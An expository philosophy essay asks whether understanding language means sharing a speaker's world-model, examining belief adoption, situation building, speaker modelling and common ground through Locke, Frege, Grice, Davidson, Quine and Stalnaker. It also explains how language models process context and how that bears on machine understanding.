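# Does understanding language mean sharing another mind's picture of the world, and can machines do it?

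## The claim, four ways to read it, and the terms it needs

On one common view, understanding a message means taking its content into one's own picture of reality. For example, a driver reads on a council notice that the river bridge has closed. She adds the closure to her picture of the town and takes another road home. The official who wrote the notice already had the closure in his picture, so they now share that small part of their pictures, though they have never met.

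Versions of this view appear in philosophy, linguistics, psychology and computer science. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, a review of fifteen years of psychological research, treat language as a set of instructions for building a mental representation of the situation that a text describes. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas, in *Working notes on language and the representation of meaning*, proposes that what an utterance means to a given person can be described compactly as the update it will make to that person's beliefs. Fiction shows the difference between these similar proposals. A child who hears a fairy tale can build a representation of a wolf in a grandmother's bed without changing her beliefs about wolves.

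### Ana, Ben and the key

Ana tells Ben, "The key was in the blue box. I have moved it to the drawer." Ben understands her. What has happened in Ben's mind?

Ben may have come to believe that the key is in the drawer, which is *belief adoption*. He may have represented a small scene in which a blue box no longer holds a key and a drawer does. This is *situation building*, and it leaves open whether he thinks the scene is real. He may have formed a view of what Ana believes, which is *modelling the speaker*. And the key's new place may have become *common ground*, something Ana and Ben take for granted with each other, so that either can now say "get it out, would you?" without explaining.

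In most conversations all four happen together, which is probably why one phrase about sharing a picture seems to cover them. With a small change to the story, some of them can happen without the others.

Suppose Ana is reading aloud from a novel. Ben follows easily, and he would be puzzled if, a page later, the heroine took the key out of the blue box. He has built the situation without adopting it, since he believes nothing new about any actual key. He has also learned nothing about where Ana thinks one is.

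Ana might instead mean what she says but be out of date, because Ben took the key from the drawer ten minutes ago and has it in his pocket. He understands her perfectly well without adopting her belief about where the key is. He now keeps two separate records of its location, his own and the one he ascribes to Ana.

Lying is another problem for the slogan. If Ana tells Ben that the key is in the drawer when she knows it is in her coat, and Ben trusts her, he adds the content of her message to his picture of reality, as the claim requires. But his picture now fits hers worse than it did before she spoke. So a listener who believes a message shares that belief with the speaker only if the speaker is sincere.

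It also seems possible to believe a message without modelling anyone. Ben finds the two sentences on an unsigned slip of paper, opens the drawer and takes the key without thinking about who wrote them. Andreas's *Working notes* calls such a person a "level-zero hearer", who updates his beliefs mechanically in response to language. But Andreas also claims there that nobody can understand language without a model of the speaker's beliefs and values. Taken strictly, this would mean Ben acts on the two sentences without understanding them, which seems implausible.

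Common ground is a property of a set of people, not of any one of them. They must have the same information and also know that they share it. Geurts (2024), in *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, begins with the example of Betty, who will be in town tomorrow. If she emails Fred and Barney separately, both men have the information but don't know that they share it. If she writes to both in one message, her visit is common ground between them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example, in which Ken and Maggy each believe that they are meeting at noon, but their matching beliefs are not enough to make the meeting common ground.

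Ben could be in the same position if he overheard Ana on the phone, telling her sister about the key, and Ana did not notice him. He would believe her, picture the scene, and know what Ana thinks. But if he then said "I'll get it from the drawer", Ana would ask how he knew. Common ground also does not require belief. The encyclopedia's definition includes mutual assumptions as well as mutual knowledge and beliefs, and two people playing pirates can jointly assume that the drawer is a ship's hold.

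### World-models and situation models

A *world-model* is an agent's lasting internal representation of how things are and how they work, which the agent uses to predict, infer and act. Researchers use the term both more loosely and more strictly. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) builds on work by Yildirim and Paul to define a world-model minimally as a representation of the entities, relations or processes in a system's environment that preserves their structure and affects the system's behaviour.

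Internal states preserve structure when the relations among them mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. The condition about behaviour rules out correspondences that the system never uses, which is necessary because with enough ingenuity one can find a correspondence between almost any two complicated things. Some researchers ask for more, such as coherence across a whole domain, or the ability to run the model "offline" and work out what would happen if things were different. Ben can run his model offline in this way when he works out, without getting up, that if Ana has lied, the drawer may well be empty.

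A *situation model* is smaller and more temporary. It represents the state of affairs that one text or utterance describes, whether or not the reader believes it. Zwaan and Radvansky contrast it with a schema, which represents a stereotyped kind of situation. A reader's general knowledge of how restaurant visits go is a schema, while their representation of one lunch at Chez Pierre on a Thursday in October is a situation model.

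People build a situation model partly from the general knowledge in their world-model. Ana never said that the key was no longer in the blue box. Ben infers this from what he knows about keys and boxes. If he believes her, he also transfers the key's new place from his situation model to his world-model, where it stays.

How much Ben supplies can vary. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) cites evidence that people routinely read in a shallow, "good-enough" way and do not build fully detailed situation models. Building a situation model is a matter of degree, for people and for anything else that does it.

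### Content, reference and aboutness

The *content* of a sentence or a mental state is what it represents as being the case. Ben can believe, doubt or hope that the key is in the drawer, and the content stays the same while his attitude changes. *Reference* is the relation between an expression, or a state of mind, and the particular thing it picks out. "The blue box" refers to one box. Words alone often don't settle which thing is meant. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Geurts gives the example "She did it", which makes little sense until the common ground supplies who "she" is and what "it" was. In a kitchen with nine drawers, the common ground must also supply which one Ana means by "the drawer".

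Two beliefs can be about the same object and still differ in content. Suppose Ben believes that the key is in the drawer but does not know that it is the key to a neighbour's safe. He does not believe that the key to the neighbour's safe is in the drawer, though it is the same key. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) give another example in *Intentionality*. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, whatever anyone believes. But a person can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless.

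*Intentionality* is the philosophers' word for being about something, as a belief can be but an iceberg is not. The word comes from a Latin verb for aiming or stretching towards something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that an intention is only one of many states that have it, along with beliefs, hopes, love and hatred. A belief about somebody else's belief has higher-order intentionality, and modelling the speaker is an example of this.

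Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874. According to the encyclopedia, the passage where he did so contains three theses. The first is that mental states are directed towards things other than themselves. The second is that the objects of these states have "intentional inexistence", an obscure phrase that may mean that they exist inside the mind, that they need not exist at all, or both. The third is that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality.

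Intentionality is an odd relation because its object does not have to exist. Cleopatra can't kiss Caesar unless there is a Caesar, but a reader can love Anna Karenina. If Ana made up the key to get Ben out of the room, Ben's belief is still about a key, and it is a different belief from the one he would have had if she had made up a spoon. We can't remove the oddness by saying that his belief is about the idea of a key, which does exist in his head, because he expects to find a key in the drawer, not an idea. Dennett and Haugeland give the same reason in the case of Poseidon and his worshippers.

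Ink on a page can be about Napoleon even though ink is not mental. The usual explanation is that the marks are about Napoleon only because people who have beliefs about him use them to communicate. The marks have *derived* intentionality, or aboutness, while the beliefs have *original* intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland imagine an encyclopedia whose owners load all its data into a computer that answers typed questions. A naive user might feel that someone was in there, but on the usual view the computer is still a tool, and any aboutness it has comes from the people who use it. Dennett and Haugeland find this theme persuasive but add that it is not really an argument, and the approach they consider most promising denies that human mental states have original intentionality either. A family of competing theories tries to explain what gives any state its aboutness.

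### How a language model works

A *language model* is a neural network, in effect a very large numerical function, that takes in a text and gives out a probability for each possible next piece of text. The pieces are *tokens*. Common words are usually single tokens and rarer ones split into parts: in an example from a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, "Leiden" becomes "Lei" and "den". For a text with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the model computes

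P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. Give a good model Ana's two sentences followed by "The key is now in the", and "drawer" should get a high probability. To produce a longer text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the result.

The probabilities depend on the network's *weights*, which can number from millions to more than a trillion and start out random. In *pretraining*, an algorithm works through a body of text, often trillions of words long. At each position, it takes the probability P that the model gave the actual next token, calculates a penalty of −log P, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that penalty. If the model gave "drawer" a probability of 0.20, the penalty is 1.61 (in natural logarithms), and an adjustment that raises the probability to 0.21 reduces the penalty to 1.56. No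 one programs in what a drawer is. Developers then train the network further on example conversations and people's rankings of its answers, so that it answers questions rather than just continuing text. After that, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

When a user submits a text, the network converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors layer by layer. A mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, so the vector for "it" in Ana's message can carry information from "key". These changing vectors are the model's internal activity. The network computes them afresh for each text, which is why van Duijn and colleagues describe language models as memory-less functions. Answering a prompt does not change the network's weights. A chatbot can refer back to the start of a conversation because the software around it feeds the earlier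 messages in again.

So a text can affect a language model in two ways. If Ana's message is used as training material, it shifts the weights very slightly, and the shift remains in every later use of the model. If the message is given as context, it changes the model's internal activity, possibly a great deal, but it leaves the weights unchanged and its effect ends when the text is removed. People don't separate the two so cleanly: Ben hears Ana once, follows her while she talks, and still knows on Thursday where the key is. In a language model, following a text and learning from it permanently are separate processes, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

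It is tempting to conclude from all this that a language model only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot represent a key or a drawer. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. It confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does, and it also ignores the training that comes after pretraining. (Rejecting a bad argument against representation does not, of course, supply a good one in favour.)

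Developers train current systems on images as well as text, and some on sequences of robot actions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check. Ordinary code around the network, which van Duijn and colleagues call the *harness*, lets the system search for information, run programs and keep records between calls. Records that the harness saves and later pastes back in are still context, even if they look like memory.

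### The question for machines

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues suggest that anyone asking whether machines understand should ask "Does S understand T?" and specify both S and T. S might be a trained network with frozen weights, or the same network with its tools. T might be English, where a key is, or Ana.

They also distinguish accounts that define understanding by what a system has inside from accounts that define it by what the system can do. For example, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other applies Newton's formula, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who judges by test scores will credit the table with the deeper understanding, while someone who judges by internal structure will credit the formula. The claim about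 sharing a world-model is about what is inside, so good answers from a machine are evidence for it but cannot settle it. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room relies on this gap between good answers and what produces them. In it, a man who knows no Chinese gives good Chinese answers by following a rulebook.

When a language model is given Ana's message, the question to ask depends on the reading. For belief adoption, the question is whether the message can create a lasting state that works like a belief that the key is in the drawer and affects answers in other conversations and under other wordings. Text in the context doesn't change the model's weights, so this is mostly a question about training, though someone might reasonably count a state that lasts only as long as the context as a short-lived belief.

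To test for situation building, we can check whether the network's internal activity, as it processes the message, records that the key is in the drawer and no longer in the box, and whether its answers depend on that record. Testing whether the network models the speaker requires a longer story, in which Ana goes out and Ben puts the key in his pocket. The network would then have to distinguish where Ana thinks the key is from where it actually is.

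Common ground belongs to a group, so on that reading the question is about the person and the system together. Can they take anything for granted with each other when the person remembers yesterday's conversation and the network has no trace of it unless the harness supplies one? Every reading also leaves open whether any state of the machine is about a key in its own right or only because people interpret it that way.

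## Philosophical arguments about what passes from speaker to hearer

The oldest of these arguments is John Locke's, in *Selections from An Essay concerning Human Understanding, Book 3*, first published in 1690. Locke points out that people can't see one another's thoughts, so to live together they need words as outward signs of them. When Ana says "key", the word stands for an idea in her mind, and by Locke's standard she speaks intelligibly only if it brings the same idea to Ben's mind.

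Locke saw how hard it is for speaker and hearer to have the same idea. A child who has noticed only that gold is bright and yellow will call the same colour in a peacock's tail "gold". Someone who has learnt that gold is also heavy and can be melted uses the same word for a richer idea. Speakers assume that their ideas match and rarely check, and nobody can make them match. If understanding requires an exact match, a child and a goldsmith never understand each other about gold, which is hard to believe when one asks the other to pass a gold ring.

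*Locke's Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Hauptli, 2015) quotes the philosopher Paul Guyer's objection that we are not normally talking about our ideas. Ana, for example, is telling Ben about a key, not about her idea of it. A follower of Locke can accept this, since words can reveal a speaker's ideas without being about them. But Locke's standard doesn't require Ben to believe Ana, because her words could excite the same ideas if she were reading from a novel. Locke's argument therefore supports situation building but not belief adoption.

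The German logician Gottlob Frege held that many people can grasp the same *thought*, whereas a mental image belongs to only one person. He used "thought" to mean the content of a possible belief, not an event in anyone's head. Heck (2002), in *Do Demonstratives Have Senses?*, reconstructs the view of communication behind Frege's position. Suppose you are looking for John, and I believe that he has gone fishing. I say "John has gone fishing", a sentence whose content is exactly what I believe. You recognise that content in my words, and so you can come to believe the same thing. Heck calls this the Naïve Conception of Communication and thinks Frege held it mostly because it is so natural.

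Frege's argument about meaning starts from the naïve view. Suppose that we both also know of someone called Jack and don't realise that he is John. After my remark, you believe that John has gone fishing but not that Jack has. This would be hard to explain if the name contributed only the man himself to the meaning of the sentence, so the sentence seems to convey a way of thinking about him too. Here again, understanding doesn't require belief, because grasping a thought means entertaining it, and judging it true is a further act.

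### From understanding to belief

The British philosopher Paul Grice made belief part of the theory of meaning. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) first points out that spots can't mean measles if the patient doesn't have measles, but three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has miscounted. He then tries to explain this difference.

Grice argues that a speaker means something by an utterance, roughly, when she intends it to produce a belief by means of the hearer's recognition of that very intention. Using the bell to make other people believe something is therefore not enough. If I leave B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder to make a detective suspect B, I haven't told the detective anything. Making the intention open isn't enough either. Herod openly presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, intending her to believe that John is dead and to see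 that he intends it, but this still isn't telling her. The hearer's recognition of the intention must also help produce the belief, which Grice shows by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would do so only if he thought that someone was trying to inform him, and not just doodling.

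For Grice, recognising the speaker's intention must give the hearer a reason to believe, which the hearer can reject. He imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt as a request to blush. Grice thinks the grunt means nothing because the man cannot control the blush. Later theorists disagree about when the speaker has succeeded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version on which she succeeds if and only if the hearer comes to believe her. *The Inferential Model of Human Communication*, a textbook chapter, instead defines success as the hearer recognising what she is trying to communicate. The textbook's version is closer to the ordinary meaning of "understand", since a jury can understand the prosecutor and still acquit.

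Speakers do not always aim to make hearers believe what they say. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, considers cases of reminding and examination. A pupil who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo was in 1815 doesn't hope to teach him the date. Grice later replied that the speaker may intend only for the hearer to think that she believes what she says. This works for the examination, but the hearer then forms a belief about the speaker instead of adopting the speaker's belief.

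Grice leaves open why a hearer should accept what he recognises. Tyler Burge offers an answer in "Content Preservation" (1993). Graham (2018), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, states Burge's Acceptance Principle: a person is entitled to accept what someone presents as true, if it is intelligible to him, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge's reason is that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and we can presume, other things being equal, that rational sources present truths. *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) describes how Burge compares communication with memory. Someone working through a long proof relies on memory to retain the earlier steps, but memory adds nothing to the justification for those steps. Burge thinks communication can preserve content between two people in the same way. According to Graham, it follows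 that if a sender knows something *a priori*, as a mathematician knows a theorem, a hearer can come to know it *a priori* by accepting it.

Graham raises three doubts about Burge's justification for the principle. One problem is that a rational person can have excellent reasons to lie. Even if Burge is right, his principle concerns what a hearer is entitled to do with a message that he already finds intelligible. It is a good defence of believing what we are told as a policy, but it can't show that understanding a message consists in believing it.

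### Agreement as a precondition

Donald Davidson argued that people must share a great deal before they can understand each other. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973) he imagines an interpreter faced with a speaker of an unfamiliar language. She can find out which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. But the speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, and she knows neither. Davidson proposes that she assume the speaker is mostly right, judged by what she herself believes. If he holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby, and not otherwise, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

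Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, an interpreter must assume that a speaker is right about most things. An interpreter who found the speaker wrong about nearly everything would have no reason to think she had identified his beliefs at all. The principle also applies between speakers of the same language. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", he may well be using the word differently rather than misjudging where the small mast stands.

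The argument supports the view that people who understand each other have world-models that overlap a lot, but this overlap exists before they speak and consists mostly of ordinary beliefs. A flat-earther and a geographer can argue about the horizon because both believe in ships, water and eyesight, and neither has to accept anything the other says about the horizon. The overlap also need not be common ground, meaning beliefs that both recognize as shared.

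Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that the principle of charity sometimes gives the wrong interpretation. Suppose Paul arrives at a party, sees a man drinking from a martini glass, and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man is drinking water and is not a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is in the garden, where Paul hasn't been, and happens to be a philosopher. Making Paul's statement true would mean taking him to be talking about the man in the garden, which is absurd. A good interpreter would instead attribute to Paul the mistake that anyone in his position would make. Davidson can still hold that interpretation needs a general background of agreement, but where the speaker's view of the world differs from the interpreter's, she needs a model of his view as well as her own.

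### Lies, opponents, questions and orders

A hearer can understand a claim without believing it. Ben can suspect that Ana is lying about the drawer only if he understands what she said about it. Similarly, when a minister says that a new bridge is safe and an engineer honestly disagrees, the engineer must understand the claim she is rejecting. If understanding the claim meant believing it, she would have to believe that the bridge is safe in order to deny that it is.

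Fiction raises the same problem, and so do ordinary conditionals and questions. In "If the bridge is closed, we'll take the ferry", the first clause has the same content as it would if asserted on its own, but a listener can understand it without believing anything about whether the bridge is closed. As Frege pointed out, a yes-or-no question contains the same thought as the corresponding assertion, and the person who asks it usually doesn't know the answer.

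A speaker who gives an order is trying to get the hearer to act, rather than to believe a description. Grice therefore widened his formula from producing a belief to producing some effect, which may be an action. A policeman who stops a car by waving means something by the wave, while one who stops it by standing in the road does not. A driver can fully understand the wave and still accelerate. A promise also commits the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when Barney tells Betty he will feed the cat, it becomes common ground that he has committed himself to doing so, which is more than a prediction that he will.

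A defender of belief adoption could reply that the hearer always comes to believe *something*. *Working notes on language and the representation of meaning* holds that all speech, including lies, tends to alter the listener's beliefs. Ben now believes that Ana wants him to look in the drawer. But she didn't tell him that, so his new belief doesn't support the claim that he takes in the content of her message.

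A better reply appeals to the purpose of assertion. In *The Sense of Communication*, Heck (1995) argues that a basic purpose of assertion is to pass on beliefs, and that assertions are invitations to believe as well as expressions of belief. This seems right, because if hearers never accepted assertions, there would be little point in making them, and lying would stop working too. Heck's view also explains why understanding and belief so often come together, though people also understand assertions they don't believe.

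So belief adoption fails as an account of understanding, though it may be a large part of the purpose of assertion. Whether people briefly believe everything they understand before rejecting some of it is a question for experiments. Common ground fails as an account in the same cases. If Betty suspects that Wilma is lying when she says that Fred snores, Betty understands her, but it does not become common ground that Fred snores. These cases don't rule out situation building or modelling the speaker, because the engineer can picture a safe bridge and knows that the minister claims to believe the bridge is safe.

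### The right man in the wrong way

Situation building can fail even when the hearer's model is about the right things and ascribes the right properties to them. The philosopher Brian Loar showed this in 1976 with an example that *Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference* discusses at length. Smith and Jones are watching a man give an interview on television. They don't realise that he is someone they see on the train every morning and have just been talking about. Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, but Jones thinks he means the man on the train. Jones now believes the right thing of the right man, but he has misunderstood Smith. If he asks whether Smith worked it out from what the man reads on the train, Smith will be baffled.

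Loar concluded that what Smith communicates includes a way of thinking about the man. A popular theory builds on this, holding that the hearer must think of him in a way sufficiently similar to the speaker's. *Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference* argues that no version of the theory works. In one example, Paula tells Charlotte "You are tall". Paula thinks of Charlotte as the person she is addressing, and Charlotte thinks of herself in the first person, yet Charlotte understands. In another, Rudolf Lingens secretly writes novels as Leo Peter. Gustav Lauben, unaware of this, asks Lingens to deliver a note to Peter that reads "You are a great writer". Lingens then gets amnesia, reads the note and takes it to be for himself. The speaker's "you" and the hearer's "I" are related just as they were for Paula and Charlotte, but Lingens has misunderstood. The paper's alternative explanation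 is that Lingens and Jones have identified the right person only by luck, without knowing that they have.

Heck had already connected understanding with knowledge. We care about understanding people because we use them as sources of information, and we don't want beliefs from them that are true only by luck. Suppose that Eric Blair, who wrote as George Orwell, loses his memory and enters a hospital. His doctor doesn't know who he is and happens to name him "George Orwell". A colleague, thinking of the author, remarks that George Orwell wrote *1984*, and the doctor takes this to be about her patient. Her new belief is true and concerns the right man under the right name, but it isn't knowledge, because she is right only by luck.

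Ana's message suggests that speaker and hearer can't share exactly the same content. Her words "I have moved it" express a first-person belief that only she can have, while Ben comes to believe that *she* has moved it. Frege noticed this difficulty and suggested that a man who tells others "I was wounded" must use "I" in a sense they can grasp, perhaps "he who is speaking to you at this moment". Heck replies that such descriptions help a hearer work out who is meant but are not part of what the speaker says. If someone tells Bill Clinton "You are a philosopher", a bystander can contradict her by pointing at him and saying "He is not", without mentioning whom she was addressing.

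Heck argues that a hearer can understand a speaker without thinking of the thing in question in exactly the same way, but only within limits set by the context. Suppose two people see the bow of a ship sticking out from one side of a large building and the stern from the other, and don't realise that there is only one ship. One of them points to the bow and says "That ship is an aircraft carrier". Her companion may see the bow from a different angle and still understand her. If he thinks she means the ship whose stern he can see, he has misunderstood her, even though it is the same ship.

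These cases rule out belief adoption and situation building if "sharing" means having a perfect copy, but not if the hearer's state only has to be suitably related to the speaker's. Kriempardis's *Shared Content as Speaker Meaning*, for example, defends a minimal notion of shared content as what speaker and hearer share or aim to share. Common ground seems harder to defend, because until Jones mentions the train, he and Smith could each assume that they have the same information about the same person. The cases give some support to modelling the speaker, since Jones's mistake was about which man Smith had in mind. But Heck points out that a hearer can understand "Hesperus is a planet" without any thoughts about how the speaker thinks of Hesperus. He has to know what she is referring to, but he doesn't need to know how the world looks to her.

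### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

W. V. Quine doubted that there is a fact about which things a hearer has picked out. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist notices that speakers of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" also fits, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of one, and to point at one is to point at the other. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't settle the matter, because the linguist must first translate "is the same as". A rival who prefers rabbit parts can translate the local phrase as "belongs with" and adjust the rest of his dictionary to fit. Quine concluded that everything people say and do, in every circumstance, does not settle what their words refer to. He thought this was also true between speakers of the same language, so Ben cannot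 prove that Ana's "key" refers to keys rather than to undetached parts of keys.

Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that the way words combine narrows the choice of translations. Suppose speakers use their word for "white" with "gavagai" when the whole animal is white, but not when only one foot is. If "gavagai" applied to parts of rabbits, a white foot should be enough. A translator who thinks it does apply to parts can reinterpret "white" too, but the new meaning then has to fit everywhere else the word occurs.

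Davidson accepted that reference is indeterminate in this way but thought this mattered little. Fahrenheit and Celsius assign different numbers to the same temperatures, but there is still a fact about how warm it is. Similarly, two schemes of translation may assign different objects to Ana's words without differing on when her sentences are true or what follows from them, so Ben will look in the drawer on either scheme. Quine's argument threatens all four readings if sharing requires a determinate fact about what each person's beliefs refer to, but none of them if it is enough for their states to match in structure and use. The argument also relies on the premise that behaviour is the only relevant evidence. Philosophers who think a word's causal history fixes its reference will reject that premise.

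### Understanding without a shared code

"A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs", a 1986 paper by Davidson, argues that speaker and hearer can communicate without sharing a set of meanings learned in advance. The title is a boast by Mrs Malaprop in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, and audiences know that she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Davidson suggests that a hearer starts with a *prior theory*, which is how he expects to interpret the speaker, and ends up with a *passing theory*, which is how he does interpret her on this occasion. To communicate, they need to share only the passing theory, and nobody can learn that in advance, because people improvise it from wit, luck and what they know of each other. Davidson concluded that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is what many philosophers and linguists have supposed.

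*Tu le conservrais pour moi?* (JLS, 2011) quotes an example from Grice in which the speaker makes no slip. A friend's small daughter wrongly thinks that a certain French sentence means "Help yourself to a piece of cake". Grice says the sentence to her when there is cake nearby, and she helps herself, as he intended. He holds that he meant she should have some cake, whatever the sentence means in French. *Working notes on language and the representation of meaning* retells a story about the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who left a dinner party saying "Fuck you very much for dinner". Her host replied that she was very welcome.

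The best reply is that all these people still rely on a shared code. The audience gets from "epitaphs" to "epithets" because it knows both words, and Anscombe's host had heard the usual formula many times. Even Grice's example requires the girl to have a settled, if mistaken, view of what the sentence means. Davidson could agree that a common language helps a great deal and still deny that it is sufficient, or that every exchange needs one. None of the four readings depends on a fixed code, though common ground can no longer simply include the dictionary meaning of whatever the speaker says. These cases support the reading based on modelling the speaker, because that is how the hearer works out what the odd words must mean.

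The linguist Michael Reddy thought that English makes the idea of transfer seem more natural than it is. In "The Conduit Metaphor" (1979), he collected expressions such as "getting an idea across" and "putting thoughts into words". He estimated that at least 70% of English expressions about communication rely on a picture in which speakers pack thoughts into words and listeners take them out. This picture makes understanding look effortless, so any failure seems to need a special explanation.

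Reddy's alternative is a story about toolmakers. They live in separate sectors of a wheel-shaped compound, each with its own terrain, and can exchange only sheets of instructions. A man who lives among trees designs a wooden rake for clearing leaves and sends out the plans. His neighbour, who has mostly rocks, builds the head out of stone, finds the rake far too heavy, and turns it into a pick. The two men exchange many more sheets before they work out how their surroundings differ.

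Reddy is right that only sounds and marks cross from one person to another, but this is compatible with people sharing a picture, just as two people can own matching keys without any metal having passed between them. Reddy's toolmakers are doing something very like situation building, which Zwaan and Radvansky also describe as following instructions. Still, Reddy's argument counts against expecting the hearer's model to match the speaker's by default. The toolmakers can't treat the design as common ground until they have compared results, and the man with the rake needs some idea of his neighbour's land to make sense of a reply about rocks.

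## Formal models of how a message changes a hearer's information

Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have tried to state exactly how a message changes what its hearer takes to be true. In one of the simplest models, proposed by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in 1978, an assertion rules out possibilities. Suppose Ana and Ben take it for granted that the key is in the blue box, the drawer or Ana's coat, and that the back door is either locked or unlocked. If we consider only the key and the door, there are six *possible worlds*, or complete ways things might be. When Ana says "The key is in the drawer" and Ben accepts it, only the two worlds with the key in the drawer remain, one with the door locked and one with it unlocked.

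Stalnaker called the set of live possibilities the *context set*. If C is the context set before Ana speaks, and P is the set of worlds in which her claim is true, the new context set is their intersection,

C′ = C ∩ P,

which contains the worlds that belong to both. In a teaching handout, Sider, in *Stalnaker on Assertion*, quotes Stalnaker's condition that nobody in the conversation objects. The formula therefore applies only to assertions that the others let stand, and it can't predict which ones they will.

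Pagin (2007), in *Pragmatics*, lists Stalnaker's rules for sensible assertions, one of which is that the claim should be true in some of the live worlds but not all. If Ana repeats herself, her claim is true in all of them, so the intersection changes nothing. If she now says that the key is in the coat, no worlds are left, because that is true in none of them. In real life Ben would reconsider a possibility he had ruled out, but intersection never restores a world, so the model needs another rule for changing one's mind.

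Sometimes a hearer can't tell which claim a sentence makes. In an example Sider discusses, someone says of an unseen woman in the next room, "That is either Zsa Zsa Gabor or Elizabeth Anscombe." On a standard theory, "that" picks out whoever is actually there. If she is Gabor, the claim is that Gabor is Gabor or Anscombe, which is true in every world and rules out nothing. If she is Tricia Nixon, the claim is true in no world and rules out everything. Yet the hearer learns that the woman isn't Tricia Nixon. Stalnaker's solution is to ask, for each live world, whether the sentence would be true there if it were uttered there. It would be false only in the world where the woman is Nixon, so the hearer discards that world. In the same way, if Ben doesn't know which drawer Ana means, he can keep the worlds where the key is in whichever drawer she means.

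A hearer can let an assertion stand without believing it. Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) defines common ground in terms of *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for some purpose. In his version of the martini story, Alice calls someone "the man with the martini". Bob knows the man is drinking Perrier, but he lets the mistake pass because the drink doesn't matter. They could both know about the Perrier, and know that they both know, and still use that description. The context set then excludes the actual world, although neither of them has a false belief.

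A message can also change the common ground when the hearer rejects it. Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport, and Bob replies that her sister can take a bus. He has rejected Alice's claim, but they now both take for granted that she has a sister. They also take for granted that she made the claim, since each knows the other heard it.

The model is highly idealised. An equation such as 17 × 23 = 391 is true in every possible world, so the model wrongly implies that a pupil who hears it for the first time learns nothing. The model also takes the set P as given and does not explain how Ben gets from the sounds Ana makes to that set.

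### Shared information and common ground

Geurts, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that a set of worlds cannot distinguish common ground from information people merely happen to share. When Ben overhears Ana's phone call to her sister, he and Ana both believe that the key is in the drawer, and neither knows about the door. Their shared information is the same set of two worlds that remained when Ana told him directly. The set does not show whether each knows that the other knows.

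Other speech acts cause similar trouble. If a promise only ruled out the worlds in which it is broken, it would be no different from a prediction. Theorists have added a to-do list that commands update and a stack of open questions that questions update, but Geurts considers these additions ad hoc.

His objection succeeds against the bare set of worlds. Stalnaker's later theory has an answer to it, because there the set comes from what each person accepts and what each believes about the others. This makes it a version of the view that common ground consists of *mutual belief*. To define mutual belief, start with a claim p and count upwards:

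- A group believes p to order 1 if everyone in it believes p.
- A group believes p to order n + 1 if everyone in it believes that the group believes p to order n.

When Ben overhears the call unnoticed, he and Ana both believe that the key is in the drawer, which is order 1. They don't reach order 2, because Ana doesn't think that Ben knows. If she sees him in the hall mirror as he listens, but he doesn't realise, each believes that both of them know, which is order 2. They don't reach order 3, because Ben still thinks that Ana is unaware of him. If he then notices her watching him, and she doesn't realise, they reach order 3 but not order 4.

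Geurts quotes a definition by Kent Bach and Robert Harnish that stops at order 3. By that definition, the key's location is common ground in the last case, even though Ana would hardly ask Ben to fetch the key as if she had told him where it was. Bach and Harnish noted that spies and "deceptive intimates" might diverge at order 4 or above.

Stalnaker let the orders go on forever, which closes such gaps but seems to require infinitely many beliefs. Even four orders involve 30 separate propositions for two people and more than 11,000 for ten, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis found a way to avoid this problem. When Ana tells Ben face to face that the key is in the drawer, the situation gives each of them reason to believe it, and also reason to believe that the other has reason to believe they are in that situation. With some assumptions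 about how people reason, these facts generate reasons to believe at every order. People can have infinitely many reasons without forming a belief from each one, so Ana and Ben might form beliefs for only the first two or three orders.

Geurts also describes a view on which common ground consists of *commitments*. C(a, b, p) means that a is committed to b to the truth of p. For example, Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof. If Barney accepts this, each is committed to the other to its truth, so they share a commitment. If Barney asks "Are you sure?", he accepts only that Fred has committed himself.

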